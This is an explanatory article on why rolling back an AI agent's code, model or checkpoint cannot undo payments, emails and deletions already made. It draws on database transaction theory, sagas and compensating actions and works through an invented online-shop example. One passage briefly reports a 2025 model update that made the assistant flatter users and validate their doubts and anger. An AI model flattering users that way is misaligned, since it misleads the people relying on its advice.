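# Why rollback cannot undo an AI agent's side effects in the outside world

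## What a rollback restores and what it leaves in place

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out actions in several steps. The model itself only produces text, and ordinary software around it, called the harness, turns some of that text into action. *Tracking State Footprints* (Mraz, Şerban and colleagues, 2027) describes how the two run in a loop: the model requests an action in a format it learned in training, and the harness finds the request in the text, checks that the agent has permission, runs the action and returns the result. The model reads the result and proposes the next action. Each such request, for example "send email" or "refund payment", is a tool call.

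Many tool calls only fetch information. Others change something outside the agent's own memory and files, and such a change is called a side effect. The term comes from programming and doesn't imply an accident. When an agent issues a refund that a customer asked for, the refund is a side effect even though it is the purpose of the task.

Rollback means returning software, a model, a database or an agent's saved state to an earlier version. Engineers use it early when an update goes wrong because it stops the faulty version from doing more, even before anyone understands the fault. It does not undo the side effects that version has already had in bank accounts, inboxes and other companies' systems, because those are not rolled back with the agent.

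In this invented example, an online shop uses an agent for customer support. The agent can charge cards through a payment company, send email through a mail provider, edit customer records in a service hosted by another firm, and order stock from a supplier. At 09:00 the shop's developers ship a faulty update, and at 09:40 they restore the previous version. By then the agent has made 120 wrong charges of 40 euros each (4,800 euros in all), sent 300 emails, deleted 45 customer records and placed one order with the supplier. At one tool call each, that makes 466 unwanted side effects.

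### Four operations with one name

A developer who reports that the shop "rolled back" could mean any of four operations, and they restore different things.

The simplest kind of rollback is redeploying old code. In Kubernetes, a widely used system for running programs across many machines, operators describe a program in a record called a Deployment. One part of that record, the Pod template, specifies the program version and its settings. Kubernetes stores a new revision whenever the template changes. A rollback puts an older template back, after which copies of the old version start up and copies of the faulty one shut down. According to Kubernetes' *Deployments*, the template is the only part that a rollback restores. The number of running copies is set in the same record but stays as it was, because changing it does not create a revision. Deployments usually run programs that keep no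 state of their own, so the old template is about all there is to restore. For an agent, this kind of rollback restores the harness, which consists of the code, usually the written instructions for the model, and the list of tools.

Switching back to an older model replaces the part of an agent that makes the decisions and can leave the harness unchanged. OpenAI switched back in April 2025, after an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, had made it flatter users and validate their doubts and anger. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update finished rolling out on a Friday. Late that Sunday, the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation, as a stopgap. It began restoring the older model on Monday, which took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to keep the service stable and avoid new faults.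 The rollback could not take back advice that people had already read or acted on.

A slow switch matters more for an agent with tools. The shop's agent produced about 700 side effects an hour. If traffic switched models evenly over 24 hours and the pace held, the faulty version would produce roughly 8,400 more before the switch finished. Cutting off the agent's tools first would avoid that, but this is a separate step from the rollback.

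The fault may also lie outside the part being rolled back. In the spring of 2026, some users complained that Claude, Anthropic's model, was giving worse responses. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, engineers traced the complaints to three changes that affected the coding agent Claude Code and two related products. The API, which developers use to call the model directly, was unaffected. Rolling back to an older model would not have undone any of the three changes.

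Restoring a database returns the business data itself to an earlier state. PostgreSQL, a free database system, logs every change to its data files. PostgreSQL's *Continuous Archiving and Point-in-Time Recovery (PITR)* describes how an administrator who has kept a full copy and all the log since then can load the copy and replay the log to return the database to its state at a chosen moment, such as 08:59. The method can only restore the entire cluster (all the databases that one PostgreSQL server manages). It does not restore the configuration files, which administrators edit by hand.

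Suppose the shop had kept its customer records on its own PostgreSQL server. A restore to 08:59 would bring back the 45 deleted records, but it would also erase every genuine order and change of address since then. Administrators can avoid this by restoring to a second machine and copying the missing rows across, though that is closer to a repair by hand. The log covers only the database's own files. If the database held 120 rows recording payments of 40 euros, the restore would delete those rows without refunding the customers, and the shop's books would no longer show money it still held.

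### Restarting an agent from a checkpoint

The fourth operation exists because agents run for a long time and lose a lot of work when they crash. A checkpoint is a saved copy of an agent's state from which it can restart. What "state" covers varies a good deal between products. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Safe to Resume?*, examined 12 agent systems and sorted them by what a restart brings back:

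- Five, including LangGraph and CrewAI, save the framework's own records, such as the conversation, the position in the workflow and intermediate results. Files in the agent's workspace fall outside.
- Four, including Cline and Claude Code, save the files the agent is working on. Programs that were running, and files elsewhere on the machine, generally fall outside.
- Three, including E2B, save a whole isolated machine with its disk, its memory and its running processes.

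Tools within the same group still differ in what they restore. Cline lets users restore the files, the task history or both, whereas Hermes, a general-purpose agent in the same group, restores the files and removes only the latest turn of the conversation. Claude Code offers a choice much like Cline's, but Anthropic warns that its checkpoints track only edits made with the program's own editing tools. If the agent changed or deleted a file by running a shell command (an instruction to the operating system), rewinding does not bring the file back. Rewinding also doesn't normally cover edits from another session running at the same time. Anthropic's toolkit for developers who build their own agents on Claude Code includes a command that rewinds the files but not the conversation, so the model can still be reading about edits that no longer exist on disk.

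A restart also sets the agent running again, and frameworks differ in which steps they repeat. In LangGraph, according to its maker LangChain, steps before the checkpoint keep their saved results and every later step runs again, including model calls and requests to outside services, possibly with different results. CrewAI does not rerun tasks that the checkpoint records as complete. Either way, an agent restored to a point before it made a charge has no record of that charge in its own state.

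Wu and colleagues put the limit common to all these designs into a formula. They treat the agent system as a set of parts $P_1, \dots, P_n$ that change independently, such as the conversation, the workspace files and a running tool. A checkpoint covers some of these parts, the set $K$. In simplified notation, after a rollback at time $t$ the agent resumes from

$$\text{saved}(K) \;+\; \text{other}(\text{parts outside } K) \;+\; W(t)$$

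The first term is the saved state of the parts that the checkpoint covers. The second is the state of the uncovered parts, which may be current, earlier or reconstructed. $W$ is the outside world (mailboxes, payment systems, remote services) as it stands at the time of the rollback, 09:40 in the shop's case, rather than at the time of the checkpoint. A better checkpoint enlarges $K$ and so shrinks the second term, but $W$ stays as it is even when $K$ covers every part, as a full machine snapshot nearly does. No improvement in checkpointing will return $W$ to its earlier state, because Wu and colleagues define the outside world as the things that restoring an agent does not directly restore.

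### Three places where state lives

Mraz and colleagues classify state rather than operations. They sort everything an agent reads or changes into three places, and for each they ask who can observe it, whether it can return to an earlier version, and whether it can be reproduced after a failure. The second place belongs to the orchestrator, the program that assigns tasks to one or more agents and tracks progress.

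| Place | What it holds | Who can see it | Can it be reverted? | Can it be reproduced? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent itself | Its context (the text the model is working from), tool calls, unfinished files | Only the agent | Yes, with a snapshot or an isolated machine | The files it produced, yes; the context, no |
| The software that runs the agent | Plans, task status, labels that identify repeated requests | The orchestrator | Yes, because the orchestrator owns it | Yes, from its log |
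| Outside systems | Code repositories, databases, web services | Everyone who uses them | Only if the change was still a draft; otherwise a further action has to offset it | Only if doing the action twice has the same effect as doing it once |

An operator can save and reload an agent's context but cannot regenerate it from the original task, because a language model samples its output and a second run will reason differently. Mraz and colleagues describe a coding agent that crashes after weighing several possible edits but before writing any. The crash leaves the code unchanged but erases everything the agent had worked out.

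State outside the agent's system survives a crash, and other people can see it at once. If an agent triggers a deployment through another company's service, others may already be using that deployment before a later step reveals the mistake.

The scheme classifies every database as an outside system, including one on the operator's own server, which the operator can restore. Mraz and colleagues note elsewhere in the paper that a snapshot can bring back outside state that keeps versions. The third place therefore contains two kinds of state. The operator holds earlier versions of some of it and can restore them, while the rest can be restored only by someone else or not at all. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) describes the second kind when it says that payments, messages and deletions often have "no literal undo" because the agent does not own them.

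Software engineers may be less alarmed by this than they should be, because Git, the version-control system most of them use, lets them easily stage, inspect and revert changes. Mraz and colleagues developed their scheme on coding tasks partly for this reason, and they point out that most other fields have nothing comparable. Supply-chain orders and scheduling changes take effect immediately and are often permanent. The actions of a shop's support agent are much more like these than like a coding assistant's.

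Research has paid little attention to this gap. Ding and colleagues coded 435 works on agents that keep state between sessions and found 27 that offer any rollback mechanism. That count covers reverting a stored fact inside the agent, compensating for a half-finished workflow, and undoing an effect in the outside world, which they report is the rarest of the three. They describe the collection as a map of selected literature, not a complete survey, so the count reflects what researchers write about and doesn't measure how many commercial products have some way to reverse an action.

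### What changes in the shop at 09:40

The shop's developers redeployed the old code, and from 09:40 the agent makes decisions as it did at 08:59. The next customer who writes in gets a sensible reply and no surprise charge. The rollback is worth doing for that reason, but it changes only the agent's behavior from 09:40 onward.

The rollback leaves all four groups of side effects in place. Redeploying code makes no tool calls, so the payment company receives no request about the 120 charges, and the 4,800 euros stay charged. The 300 emails remain in customers' inboxes. The hosting firm carried out 45 valid requests to delete records and has no reason to think any of them was a mistake. The supplier has an order from a regular customer and may already be packing it. Loading an older model or restarting the agent from a checkpoint would not change any of this, and restoring the shop's own database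 would change only the shop's records of these events.

Some consequences now extend beyond the companies involved. *Memory-Mediated Learning Architecture*, or *MMLA* (2026), a proposed design for AI systems that adapt through memory, lists disclosures and human decisions among the things that rollback cannot undo, along with tool calls and transactions. If a customer opened one of the emails at 09:12 and cancelled an account because of it, that decision was the customer's own, and restoring an earlier version of the agent's software does not reverse it.

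The shop still has its log of what the agent did between 09:00 and 09:40 if the log was stored somewhere the rollback did not touch. If the shop kept it only in the agent's saved state or in a database restored to 08:59, the rollback would erase the list of the 466 things that need attention. Staff would want to copy the log out before the rollback, because every refund, correction or cancellation is a new action, and they need the log to know where to send it.

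## Why an action that has reached the outside world cannot be rolled back

Databases have had dependable undo for decades, but it relies on conditions that the shop's charges and emails don't meet.

A database groups related changes into a transaction, which either takes effect as a whole or leaves nothing behind. Until the transaction commits, the database can abort it and remove everything it did. Once it commits, the changes count as done and other users can see them. The computer scientist Jim Gray developed many of these methods at IBM in the 1970s, and his paper *The Transaction Concept* (1981) covers how they work and their limits.

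### How a database undoes a change

Suppose the shop keeps store credit in its own database, and a transaction lowers one customer's credit from 100 euros to 60. The database writes a log record with the transaction's name, the changed row, the old value (100) and the new value (60). Lindsay explains in *Jim Gray at IBM* (2008) that this record must reach permanent storage before the changed row does, so that the database can still reverse the change after a crash. If the transaction aborts, the database goes back through the transaction's log records and restores each old value, which returns the customer's credit to 100 euros.

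Restoring the old value would not be enough if anyone had already acted on the new one. Suppose another program read the credit while it stood at 60, therefore refused an order for 80 euros, and committed the refusal. Aborting the credit change would leave a refusal with no valid reason, and the database cannot abort it because the refusal has already committed. Gray's solution is to hide a transaction's changes from all other transactions until it commits. In practice, the database locks the row, and other programs must wait to use it.

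Undoing a change requires a record of the old value, the ability to restore it, and a guarantee that nobody has acted on the new value. A database can provide all three because it controls all access to its data.

### What is missing once a payment or a message has left

One of the shop's 120 wrong charges reduced a customer's account balance from 500 euros to 460. The bank controls that balance, so the shop could not restore it even if it had logged the original amount. The shop can only send the payment company a type of request that the company accepts.

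Writing the old figure back would also be wrong. If the customer has since spent 60 euros on groceries, the balance is 400, and resetting it to 500 would erase the grocery payment along with the 40-euro charge. Gray saw the same problem in long transactions whose changes become visible early. For quantities that change only by addition and subtraction, a system can log the difference instead of the old value. Here it would add 40 euros to reach 440, and adding 40 is correct whatever other payments happened in between. A refund works this way, as a new entry in the account, but it doesn't reverse anything the lower balance caused in the meantime, such as a declined payment.

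To undo an email, the shop would have to restore the customer's ignorance of its contents, which no log holds. The shop also cannot deliver the message and keep it hidden until it is sure, because delivery makes it visible. Gray made the same point about cash in Dr. Dobb's' *A Conversation with Jim Gray*. After handing someone a dollar bill, a person can only ask for it back, and "that is really another action." In The Register's *Deconstructing databases with Jim Gray*, he said that changes are reversible as long as they stay inside the system, but once something leaks out, any compensation for it must also happen outside the computer's world.

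### Gray's three classes, and the rule about waiting

Gray's 1981 paper sorts actions by what an abort requires of them.

- **Unprotected** actions need no undoing, because nothing depends on the result. Gray's examples are work on temporary files and the sending of intermediate messages.
- **Protected** actions are ones that the system can undo and must undo if the transaction aborts. Ordinary database changes belong here.
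- **Real** actions are ones that nobody can undo once they have happened. Gray's examples are operations on cash dispensers and airplane wings.

Gray also counts the commit as a real action. Once a transaction commits, only another transaction can change its result. For example, an employer who has underpaid someone makes a second payment to cover the missing amount.

In the shop, the agent's half-written reply is unprotected, a change to the shop's own database is protected until it commits, and a charge or an order to a supplier is a real action. Messages are harder to classify. Gray lists conventional message operations as protected, whereas in Lindsay's restatement, messages outside the database system are real actions. Both are reasonable, since a system can delete a message still waiting in its own queue. The shop's 300 emails became real actions somewhere between the agent's request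 and the customers' inboxes.

Gray describes the string that Theseus unrolled in the Labyrinth as the first log. Theseus could use it to undo his entry, but this did not bring back the Minotaur he had killed, which "was not a protected object."

Gray's rule is that real actions must wait until the transaction commits. When a program asks for one, the system writes a description of it to the log instead of carrying it out. If the transaction aborts, the system discards the description and no action has been taken. If it commits, the system carries out the logged actions. Each action has a number, so if the system crashes partway through and starts again, it can discard the ones already done.

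When a real action turns out to be wrong, all that can be done is compensate for it, and Lindsay's example shows how little that may achieve. If someone has fired a missile, the compensation could be "debit quantity on hand and send apologies", which corrects the stock record but does not help the target.

Many of Gray's "real actions" can be at least partly remedied, so the class is wider than "irreversible". An action is irreversible if nothing the operator can do later will remove its effect. A shop cannot undo a charge, but a refund removes most of its effect. *Revisable by Design* (2026), a theoretical paper on language-model agents, similarly classes an action as irreversible if no compensation exists or if its cost is prohibitive. Its examples are a settled financial transaction and the deletion of unique data without a backup.

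Deferring actions is a serious problem for agents because a deferred action returns no result for later steps to use. Gray's example of where the transaction model "crumbles" is a travel agency that has to book flights, a car and a hotel for one trip. The agency needs each company's answer before it can settle the rest, and each company treats its booking as a finished transaction. If the customer then cancels, the agency cannot abort the bookings and has to cancel them one by one. Similarly, a software agent that needs a supplier's delivery date to write to a customer can delay the email, but it has to send the request to the supplier first.

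### The output commit problem

Research on crash recovery in groups of programs that exchange messages reached the same boundary. *A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems* (Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues, 2002) starts from the consistency rule that if one program's state includes receiving a message, the sender's state must include sending it. If a crash returns the sender to a checkpoint from before it sent the message, the receiver has to go back too. Engineers can arrange that when both programs are inside one system.

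Recovery protocols can't roll back a printer or a cash machine's customer. Elnozahy and colleagues model all such things as a single "outside world process", which cannot roll back, store state for the system or take part in recovery. Restarting the shop's agent from its 08:59 checkpoint therefore breaks the consistency rule, because the payment company still has the 120 charges and the agent's restored state has no record of them.

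Before a system sends an output, it must make sure that it could recover the state from which it sends it, whatever fails later. This is the output commit problem, which Elnozahy and colleagues credit to a 1985 paper by Strom and Yemini. A cash machine, for example, must save enough to reconstruct a withdrawal before it releases the notes. Otherwise a crash could leave the customer with the money and the bank with no record of the withdrawal.

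Strom and Yemini's patent, *Optimistic recovery in a distributed processing system*, describes an example with a printer. One program receives a message that causes it to write to a second program, which produces a line for the printer. The second program has saved its input, but the first has not yet saved the original message. If the first program crashed now, the printed line would depend on a message that the restored system had no record of. The system therefore holds the line back until the first program has logged the message. The patent allows an exception when the receiver is a database that can itself abort. The system may then send the output early and follow it with a signal to commit or abort. Output therefore has to wait when the receiver can't take part in the undo, and not simply because the receiver is remote or has a different owner.

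The research applies only partly to agents because it covers programs that stop and excludes programs that keep running and do the wrong thing. The system holds an action only until it could recover its state, whether or not the action is a good one. Even a flawless recovery system of this kind would have sent all 120 wrong charges and recorded them accurately. To catch a wrong charge, the system must hold it until someone or something has checked it. *Cordon* (2026), a design for running agents' tool calls as transactions, therefore commits an action only after checking that it is still waiting, that the agent has authority for it, and that the information that led to it is valid.

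Many recovery methods restart a program, feed it the same inputs in the same order and rely on it to do the same things again. This is harder with a language model, which may respond differently to the same inputs. Unless the harness saves each response before acting on it, a restarted agent could choose a different action after the original one has taken effect.

### Delaying, offsetting, and tasks that span two companies

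The operator has two options for a real action. One is to delay it until the task's outcome is certain, as *Atomix* (2026) and similar software do for agents by gating irreversible actions. The other is to carry it out and offset it afterwards if necessary. Database researchers developed this second approach into the saga, a series of separately committed steps, each with a compensating transaction.

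A task that touches several companies seems to need something stronger, a commit that happens everywhere or nowhere. Databases have a standard method for this, two-phase commit, which Gray and Lamport (2004) describe in detail in *Consensus on Transaction Commit*. One program acts as coordinator. In the first phase, it asks every participant to prepare. A participant that agrees saves what it needs to finish the job and reports that it is prepared, after which it may no longer back out on its own. In the second phase, the coordinator tells all participants to commit if every one has prepared, or to abort if any has refused or failed to answer in time. Gray's 1981 paper compares this to a wedding, in which the minister asks both parties before pronouncing them married.

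Two-phase commit depends on a prepared state, in which a participant has neither committed nor aborted but has promised to do whichever it is told. No participant may commit until all have reached this state. A service that offers only "charge this card" and "place this order" has no such state, because it has already committed by the time it first responds. The caller can't add one. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) makes a similar point about repeated requests: if the receiving service keeps no reliable record of the requests it has handled, better records on the caller's side will not create one.

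Companies also have a good reason not to offer two-phase commit to outsiders. If the coordinator fails after every participant has prepared, the participants cannot determine whether to commit or abort and have to wait until it recovers. That is a nuisance inside one firm, but a supplier that joined a stranger's transaction would have to keep stock aside for as long as the stranger's server was down.

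*On the impossibility of atomic commitment in multidatabase systems* (1991) shows that an all-or-nothing commit across independent databases is impossible in general if they keep their autonomy, even when nothing fails. Mullen's *Atomic commitment in multidatabase systems* proves that designers have to restrict the transactions they allow or take away some of the databases' independence. These results concern databases, but a payment company and a supplier are at least as independent of each other.

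Suppose a shop's agent has to order an engraved watch, which the supplier will not let it cancel, and book a courier, who gives no refunds. The agent delays both actions until it has checked everything it can. It then books the courier and tries to order the watch, but the supplier replies that the watch is out of stock, so the shop has paid for a courier it can't use. If the agent ordered the watch first, the courier could refuse the booking and leave the shop with the watch instead. Delaying actions protects against errors that a check can find beforehand, but the agent learns of a provider's refusal only when it makes the request.

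If the supplier offered a binding reservation, the agent could reserve the watch, book the courier, and then confirm or release the reservation depending on the courier's answer. One irreversible action per task is manageable if it comes last, but if the courier's reply were lost, the agent still wouldn't know whether to confirm or release the reservation.

The word "commit" in an agent framework can hide the fact that outside actions cannot be rolled back. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026), a study of multi-agent systems, assumes that a framework updates its own shared store in a single step. But emails and payments go out one after another while the operation is still running, and aborting the commit does not retract them.

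### What reverting the agent does achieve

Reverting stops the faulty version from making new decisions, but decisions already waiting to take effect still go ahead. If the shop's agent had scheduled 80 more emails with the mail provider for noon, the provider would send them at noon, more than two hours after the rollback. A queue built on Gray's rule is designed to survive restarts, because the system must carry out the deferred actions of every committed transaction. Queued errors are the easiest to fix, since staff can delete a waiting email, so it makes sense to clear the queues before starting on refunds.

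For everything that the faulty version does immediately, a rough estimate of the lasting damage is

$$L = a \times s \times t \times w$$

where $a$ is the number of actions per hour, $s$ is the share of traffic that goes to the new version, $t$ is the number of hours until the reversal is complete, and $w$ is the share of actions that are both wrong and irreversible. With 1,000 actions an hour, half an hour to reversal and 2 percent of actions wrong and irreversible, a full release gives

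$$1{,}000 \times 1 \times 0.5 \times 0.02 = 10$$

lasting errors. If the operator first releases the new version to 5 percent of traffic, the result is 0.5.

That 0.5 is an average. The new version would take 25 actions in the half hour, and if each independently had a 2 percent chance of being a lasting error, there would be about a 60 percent chance of no lasting errors. Agents' errors probably aren't independent, since one bad instruction tends to cause the same mistake repeatedly. In that case, most small releases would do no lasting harm, but a few would do a lot.

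The time $t$ runs from the release until the last faulty copy stops, so it includes the time before anyone notices the fault. If the operator moves traffic back at a steady rate, only half of the switching time counts toward $t$.

If only the shop's 300 emails count as irreversible, about 64 percent of the agent's 466 side effects were lasting errors. A release to 5 percent of customers would have cut the 300 to about 15 if the developers had still reacted at 09:40. But if they reverted because complaints were piling up, they might have taken much longer to act when complaints arrived at a twentieth of the rate. In the example with 1,000 actions an hour, a 5 percent release that takes ten hours to catch does as much lasting damage as a full release caught in half an hour. A small release limits the damage only if the operator can spot errors without waiting for many of them to happen, such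 as by reading through the agent's first 20 actions.

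## Compensating transactions and the saga pattern

A refund offsets one charge, but an order usually involves several companies. If the order fails halfway, some of them have already finished work that must be offset. The saga pattern organises these refunds, cancellations and releases so that none is forgotten.

*SAGAS* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) introduced the saga pattern to solve a problem inside a single database. A transaction's rows stay locked until it commits, so a long transaction delays every short one that needs the same rows. The solution was to split the long transaction into a series of short ones, $T_1, T_2, \dots, T_n$. Each commits on its own and releases its rows, so other transactions can run in between. An abort can no longer remove the earlier steps, since they have committed. The designer therefore writes a compensating transaction for each step ($C_1$ for $T_1$,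 and so on) to offset what the step did.

### How a saga recovers

The system guarantees that a saga ends in one of two ways. Either every step runs,

$$T_1, T_2, \dots, T_n$$

or some step $T_{j+1}$ fails and the system compensates the completed steps in reverse order:

$$T_1, \dots, T_j, C_j, \dots, C_1$$

The failed step needs no compensation here because the database aborts it in the ordinary way, before anyone else sees its changes.

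Compensating in reverse order matters when later steps build on earlier ones. *Recovery within Long Running Transactions*, a survey of the theory by Colombo and Pace, gives the example of an online bookshop that lowers its stock count and then packs the books. If the sale falls through, staff have to unpack the books before the system raises the count again, because if the unpacking fails, there are no books to add back.

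The system logs each step so that it can determine which compensations to run after a crash. In the scheme Colombo and Pace describe, it stores a step's compensation when the step completes. It runs the stored compensations if a later step fails and discards them if the whole saga succeeds.

Running the compensations is backward recovery. The alternative is forward recovery, which finishes the saga instead of unwinding it. For that, the system has to know how far the program had got, so it stores a save-point, which is a checkpoint taken between two steps. Suppose a saga of five steps has a save-point after $T_2$ and the computer crashes during $T_4$. The system compensates $T_3$, reloads the save-point and carries on from there:

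$$T_1, T_2, T_3, C_3, T_3, T_4, T_5$$

With a save-point after every step, the system has nothing to compensate and only repeats the interrupted step. This forward recovery works well after a crash or a short outage, but it doesn't help when a supplier has refused an order and will refuse it again.

The guarantee depends on every compensation eventually succeeding. An ordinary step may abort, but in the 1987 model a compensation may not, and the system has to restart one that a crash interrupts. Restarting doesn't help if the compensation has a bug, or if the thing it is meant to change no longer exists. The saga can then neither finish nor return to the start. Developers can prepare by writing a second version of the compensation that works differently. Otherwise a person has to resolve the failure, and in Colombo and Pace's bookshop the system notifies a human operator when a compensation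 fails. The wait does less harm than it would in one long transaction, because the completed steps have already released their rows and other customers' orders can proceed.

### One order whose supplier says no

Suppose a customer places a 40-euro order for a shop's last teapot and a set of matching cups that the supplier sends directly to the customer. The shop's agent handles the order as a saga.

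| Step | Action | Compensation |
|---|---|---|
| $T_1$ | Reserve the teapot | $C_1$: release the teapot |
| $T_2$ | Charge 40 euros | $C_2$: refund 40 euros |
| $T_3$ | Order the cups from the supplier | $C_3$: cancel the order |
| $T_4$ | Email the customer that the order is complete | None |

The supplier takes 20 minutes to answer and then refuses, because it no longer makes the cups. In the log below, we assume that the refund arrives at once and that the customer started with 200 euros.

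| Time | Log entry | Teapots free | Customer's balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00:00 | Order 7 begins | 1 | 200 |
| 10:00:01 | $T_1$ done, reservation R7 | 0 | 200 |
| 10:00:03 | $T_2$ done, charge P7 | 0 | 160 |
| 10:00:04 | $T_3$ started | 0 | 160 |
| 10:20:04 | $T_3$ failed, supplier refused | 0 | 160 |
| 10:20:06 | $C_2$ done, refund of P7 | 0 | 200 |
| 10:20:07 | $C_1$ done, R7 released | 1 | 200 |
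| 10:20:07 | Order 7 ends, compensated | 1 | 200 |

$C_3$ never runs because there is no supplier order to cancel, and $T_4$ never runs either. The log must include the numbers R7 and P7 because the refund and the release must each identify what they offset.

Both totals are back where they started, but other differences remain, and these are the residue. The customer's bank statement has two extra entries. Colombo and Pace make the same point about a returned bank transfer, which may also leave someone paying a fee. If the payment company keeps 1 euro for handling the charge, the shop is 1 euro poorer. The customer went without 40 euros for 20 minutes, and real refunds often take much longer. If someone else tried to buy the teapot at 10:10, the shop turned that person away for an order that never went through. A curious mind's *Saga Transactions* (2019), a blog post that retells the 1987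 paper, describes the same problem with the last item in a warehouse.

The email belongs last because it has no compensation. If the agent had sent it at 10:00:03, the customer would have read that the cups were coming, and at 10:20 the shop could only have sent a second email contradicting the first. The software-architecture project arc42 treats sending an email or a payout too early in a saga as a sequencing error. Waiting means the customer hears nothing for 20 minutes, unless the agent writes at once that the shop has received the order and is checking with the supplier. That message stays true however the order turns out.

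Whether the shop should charge the customer or order from the supplier first is less clear, and depends on how often each step fails and what its compensation costs. Suppose the supplier refuses 2 percent of orders and a refund costs the shop 1 euro, while customers' cards fail 5 percent of the time and cancelling with the supplier costs 8 euros. Charging first costs an average of about $0.95 \times 0.02 \times 1$, or 2 cents per order. Ordering the cups first costs about $0.98 \times 0.05 \times 8$, or 39 cents. The shop should charge first unless the supplier refuses far more often.

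### Compensatable, pivot and retriable steps

The calculation above assumes that the supplier accepts cancellations. If it doesn't, the order of the steps is no longer just a matter of cost. arc42 sorts a saga's steps into three types:

- **Compensatable** steps have a compensating action, as the reservation and the charge do.
- **Retriable** steps succeed in the end if the system repeats them often enough. Sending an email is normally one.
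- The **pivot** is the step after which the saga must run forward to the end.

These types come from research in the early 1990s on transactions that span several independent databases. A pivot is a step that the system cannot compensate for and that may keep failing however often it is retried. A transaction may contain at most one. The system commits a saga's compensatable steps first, then the pivot, then the retriable steps. If any step up to and including the pivot fails, the system can compensate for every step already completed. Once the pivot commits, all the remaining steps will eventually succeed if retried.

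When the supplier refuses cancellations, ordering the cups is the pivot. The agent reserves the teapot and charges the card before that step and sends the email after it, which is the sequence it already used. The earlier example of the engraved watch and the non-refundable courier had two pivots, so neither sequence was safe.

In a transfer between two banks, for example, withdrawing money from the sender's account is compensatable, since the bank can put it back, and depositing it in the recipient's account is retriable. If the system makes the withdrawal first, it never has to reclaim a deposit that the recipient may have spent.

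Calling a step "retriable" assumes that it will eventually succeed if repeated, and that assumption can be wrong. A deposit into a closed account will fail however often the system retries it, and someone then has to get the money to the recipient another way. A curious mind similarly warns that steps that cannot fail in theory may still fail in practice.

The rule also requires knowing, at the pivot, which steps are still to come. A fixed program specifies them in advance. An agent that chooses each action after reading the result of the last one may place an uncancellable order and only then find that it needs something else, which another company can refuse. A developer can deal with this by fixing the sequence in the harness and leaving the model to fill in the details, but this gives up some of the flexibility that made an agent attractive.

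### Reserving first and confirming later

A service can leave less residue by splitting an action into a reservation and a confirmation. Developers call this try-confirm-cancel, after the three requests that the service offers:

1. *Try* sets something aside without handing it over. A payment company blocks 40 euros on a card, or a supplier puts one set of cups on a separate shelf.
2. *Confirm* turns the reservation into a finished payment or order.
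3. *Cancel* releases it.

The caller first tries to make a reservation with every service. If all the reservations succeed, it confirms each one, and if any fails, it cancels those already made. In the teapot order, the agent would reserve the teapot, block 40 euros and ask for the cups. When the supplier refused, the agent would cancel the block and release the teapot. The payment company never moves any money, so there is nothing to refund. The only remaining effect is that for 20 minutes the customer couldn't spend the 40 euros and nobody else could buy the teapot.

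Colombo and Pace describe the same arrangement for provisional bookings at several places. The program stores two follow-up actions with each booking, a confirmation and a cancellation. At the end it runs either all the confirmations or all the cancellations.

Unlike the prepared state in two-phase commit, the reservation is an ordinary committed entry in the service's own database, and the service decides when it expires. A supplier might well agree to hold one set of cups for half an hour on those terms.

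The expiry is also the method's weak point. Suppose the supplier's reservation lapses at 10:30, and the agent confirms the card payment at 10:29 and the cups at 10:31. If the supplier has sold the cups by then, the shop has to refund a completed payment. The caller can retry a confirmation only while the reservations last, so it has to leave enough time before they expire. Like two-phase commit, the method works only with services that offer it.

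### When a compensation is sound

The discussion so far has assumed that a refund or a release works. Spelt and Even (2001) noted that people often assume compensations are correct but have paid little attention to defining or verifying them. They cite *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions* (Korth, Levy and Silberschatz, 1990) as an exception.

As Colombo and Pace restate it, the test looks at the transactions that depend on a step, meaning those that use values the step can write. A compensation is sound if these transactions come out the same whether the step ran and was then compensated, or never ran at all. Write the step $T$, its compensation $C$ and the dependent transactions $D$ as functions that turn one state of the data into the next. For a starting state $S$, soundness requires

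$$C(D(T(S))) = D(S)$$

The left side is what happened, and the right side is what the dependent transactions would have produced alone.

A bank account shows how this can fail. The balance is 100 euros. The bank wrongly deposits 50, the customer then makes a payment of 120, and the bank later removes the 50. The bank allows a payment only if the balance covers it, so

$$T(x) = x + 50, \qquad C(x) = x - 50, \qquad D(x) = \begin{cases} x - 120 & \text{if } x \ge 120 \\ x & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

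With the wrong deposit, the balance goes from 100 to 150 euros, falls to 30 after the payment, and ends at −20 after the compensation. Without the deposit, the bank would have refused the payment and the balance would still be 100. The compensation removed exactly what the deposit had added, yet the balance is 120 euros lower than it would have been.

Other payments cause no trouble. A payment of 80 leaves 20 euros either way. The bank refuses a payment of 160 in both cases, and the balance ends at 100 in both. The compensation is unsound only for payments above 100 and up to 150 euros, which are the ones that the wrong deposit made possible. In general, with balance $b$ and wrong deposit $d$, it fails for payments $p$ where

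$$b < p \le b + d$$

The compensation fails because the bank checks the balance before it allows a payment. If the bank let every payment through, the 120-euro payment would leave the account at −20 with or without the deposit and its reversal, and the compensation would be sound. A compensation can correct a number without correcting the decisions someone made because of it. Agents make this worse because they choose their next action based on whatever they have read.

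The bank could try to reverse the payment too, but the 120 euros now belong to a merchant who did nothing wrong. A reversal can also spread. Colombo and Pace describe an account that receives a transfer of 100 euros and then sends out 90. If the incoming transfer fails, the outgoing one may have to fail as well, and so may anything that relied on the 90 euros. Compensation exists largely to avoid this domino effect.

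A looser test requires only that the data still obey the rules that matter, such as "no negative balances". The teapot order passes. The release was strictly unsound, because another customer wanted the teapot at 10:10 and would have bought it if order 7 had never existed, but one unsold teapot breaks no rule. The bank account fails even the looser test, because its balance is below zero.

Colombo and Pace found that every formal approach they reviewed assumes that compensations succeed, and they consider such assumptions rigid compared with what happens in practice. A proof of soundness therefore covers the effects of a successful refund but does not guarantee that the refund will succeed.

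### What a saga gives up

The missed sale and the overdrawn account both happen because a saga's changes are visible after every step, so other people and programs can act on a state that later disappears. Garcia-Molina and Salem accepted this in exchange for shorter waits. In the teapot order, one long transaction would have locked the stock record for the full 20 minutes, and the customer at 10:10 would have had to wait for an answer.

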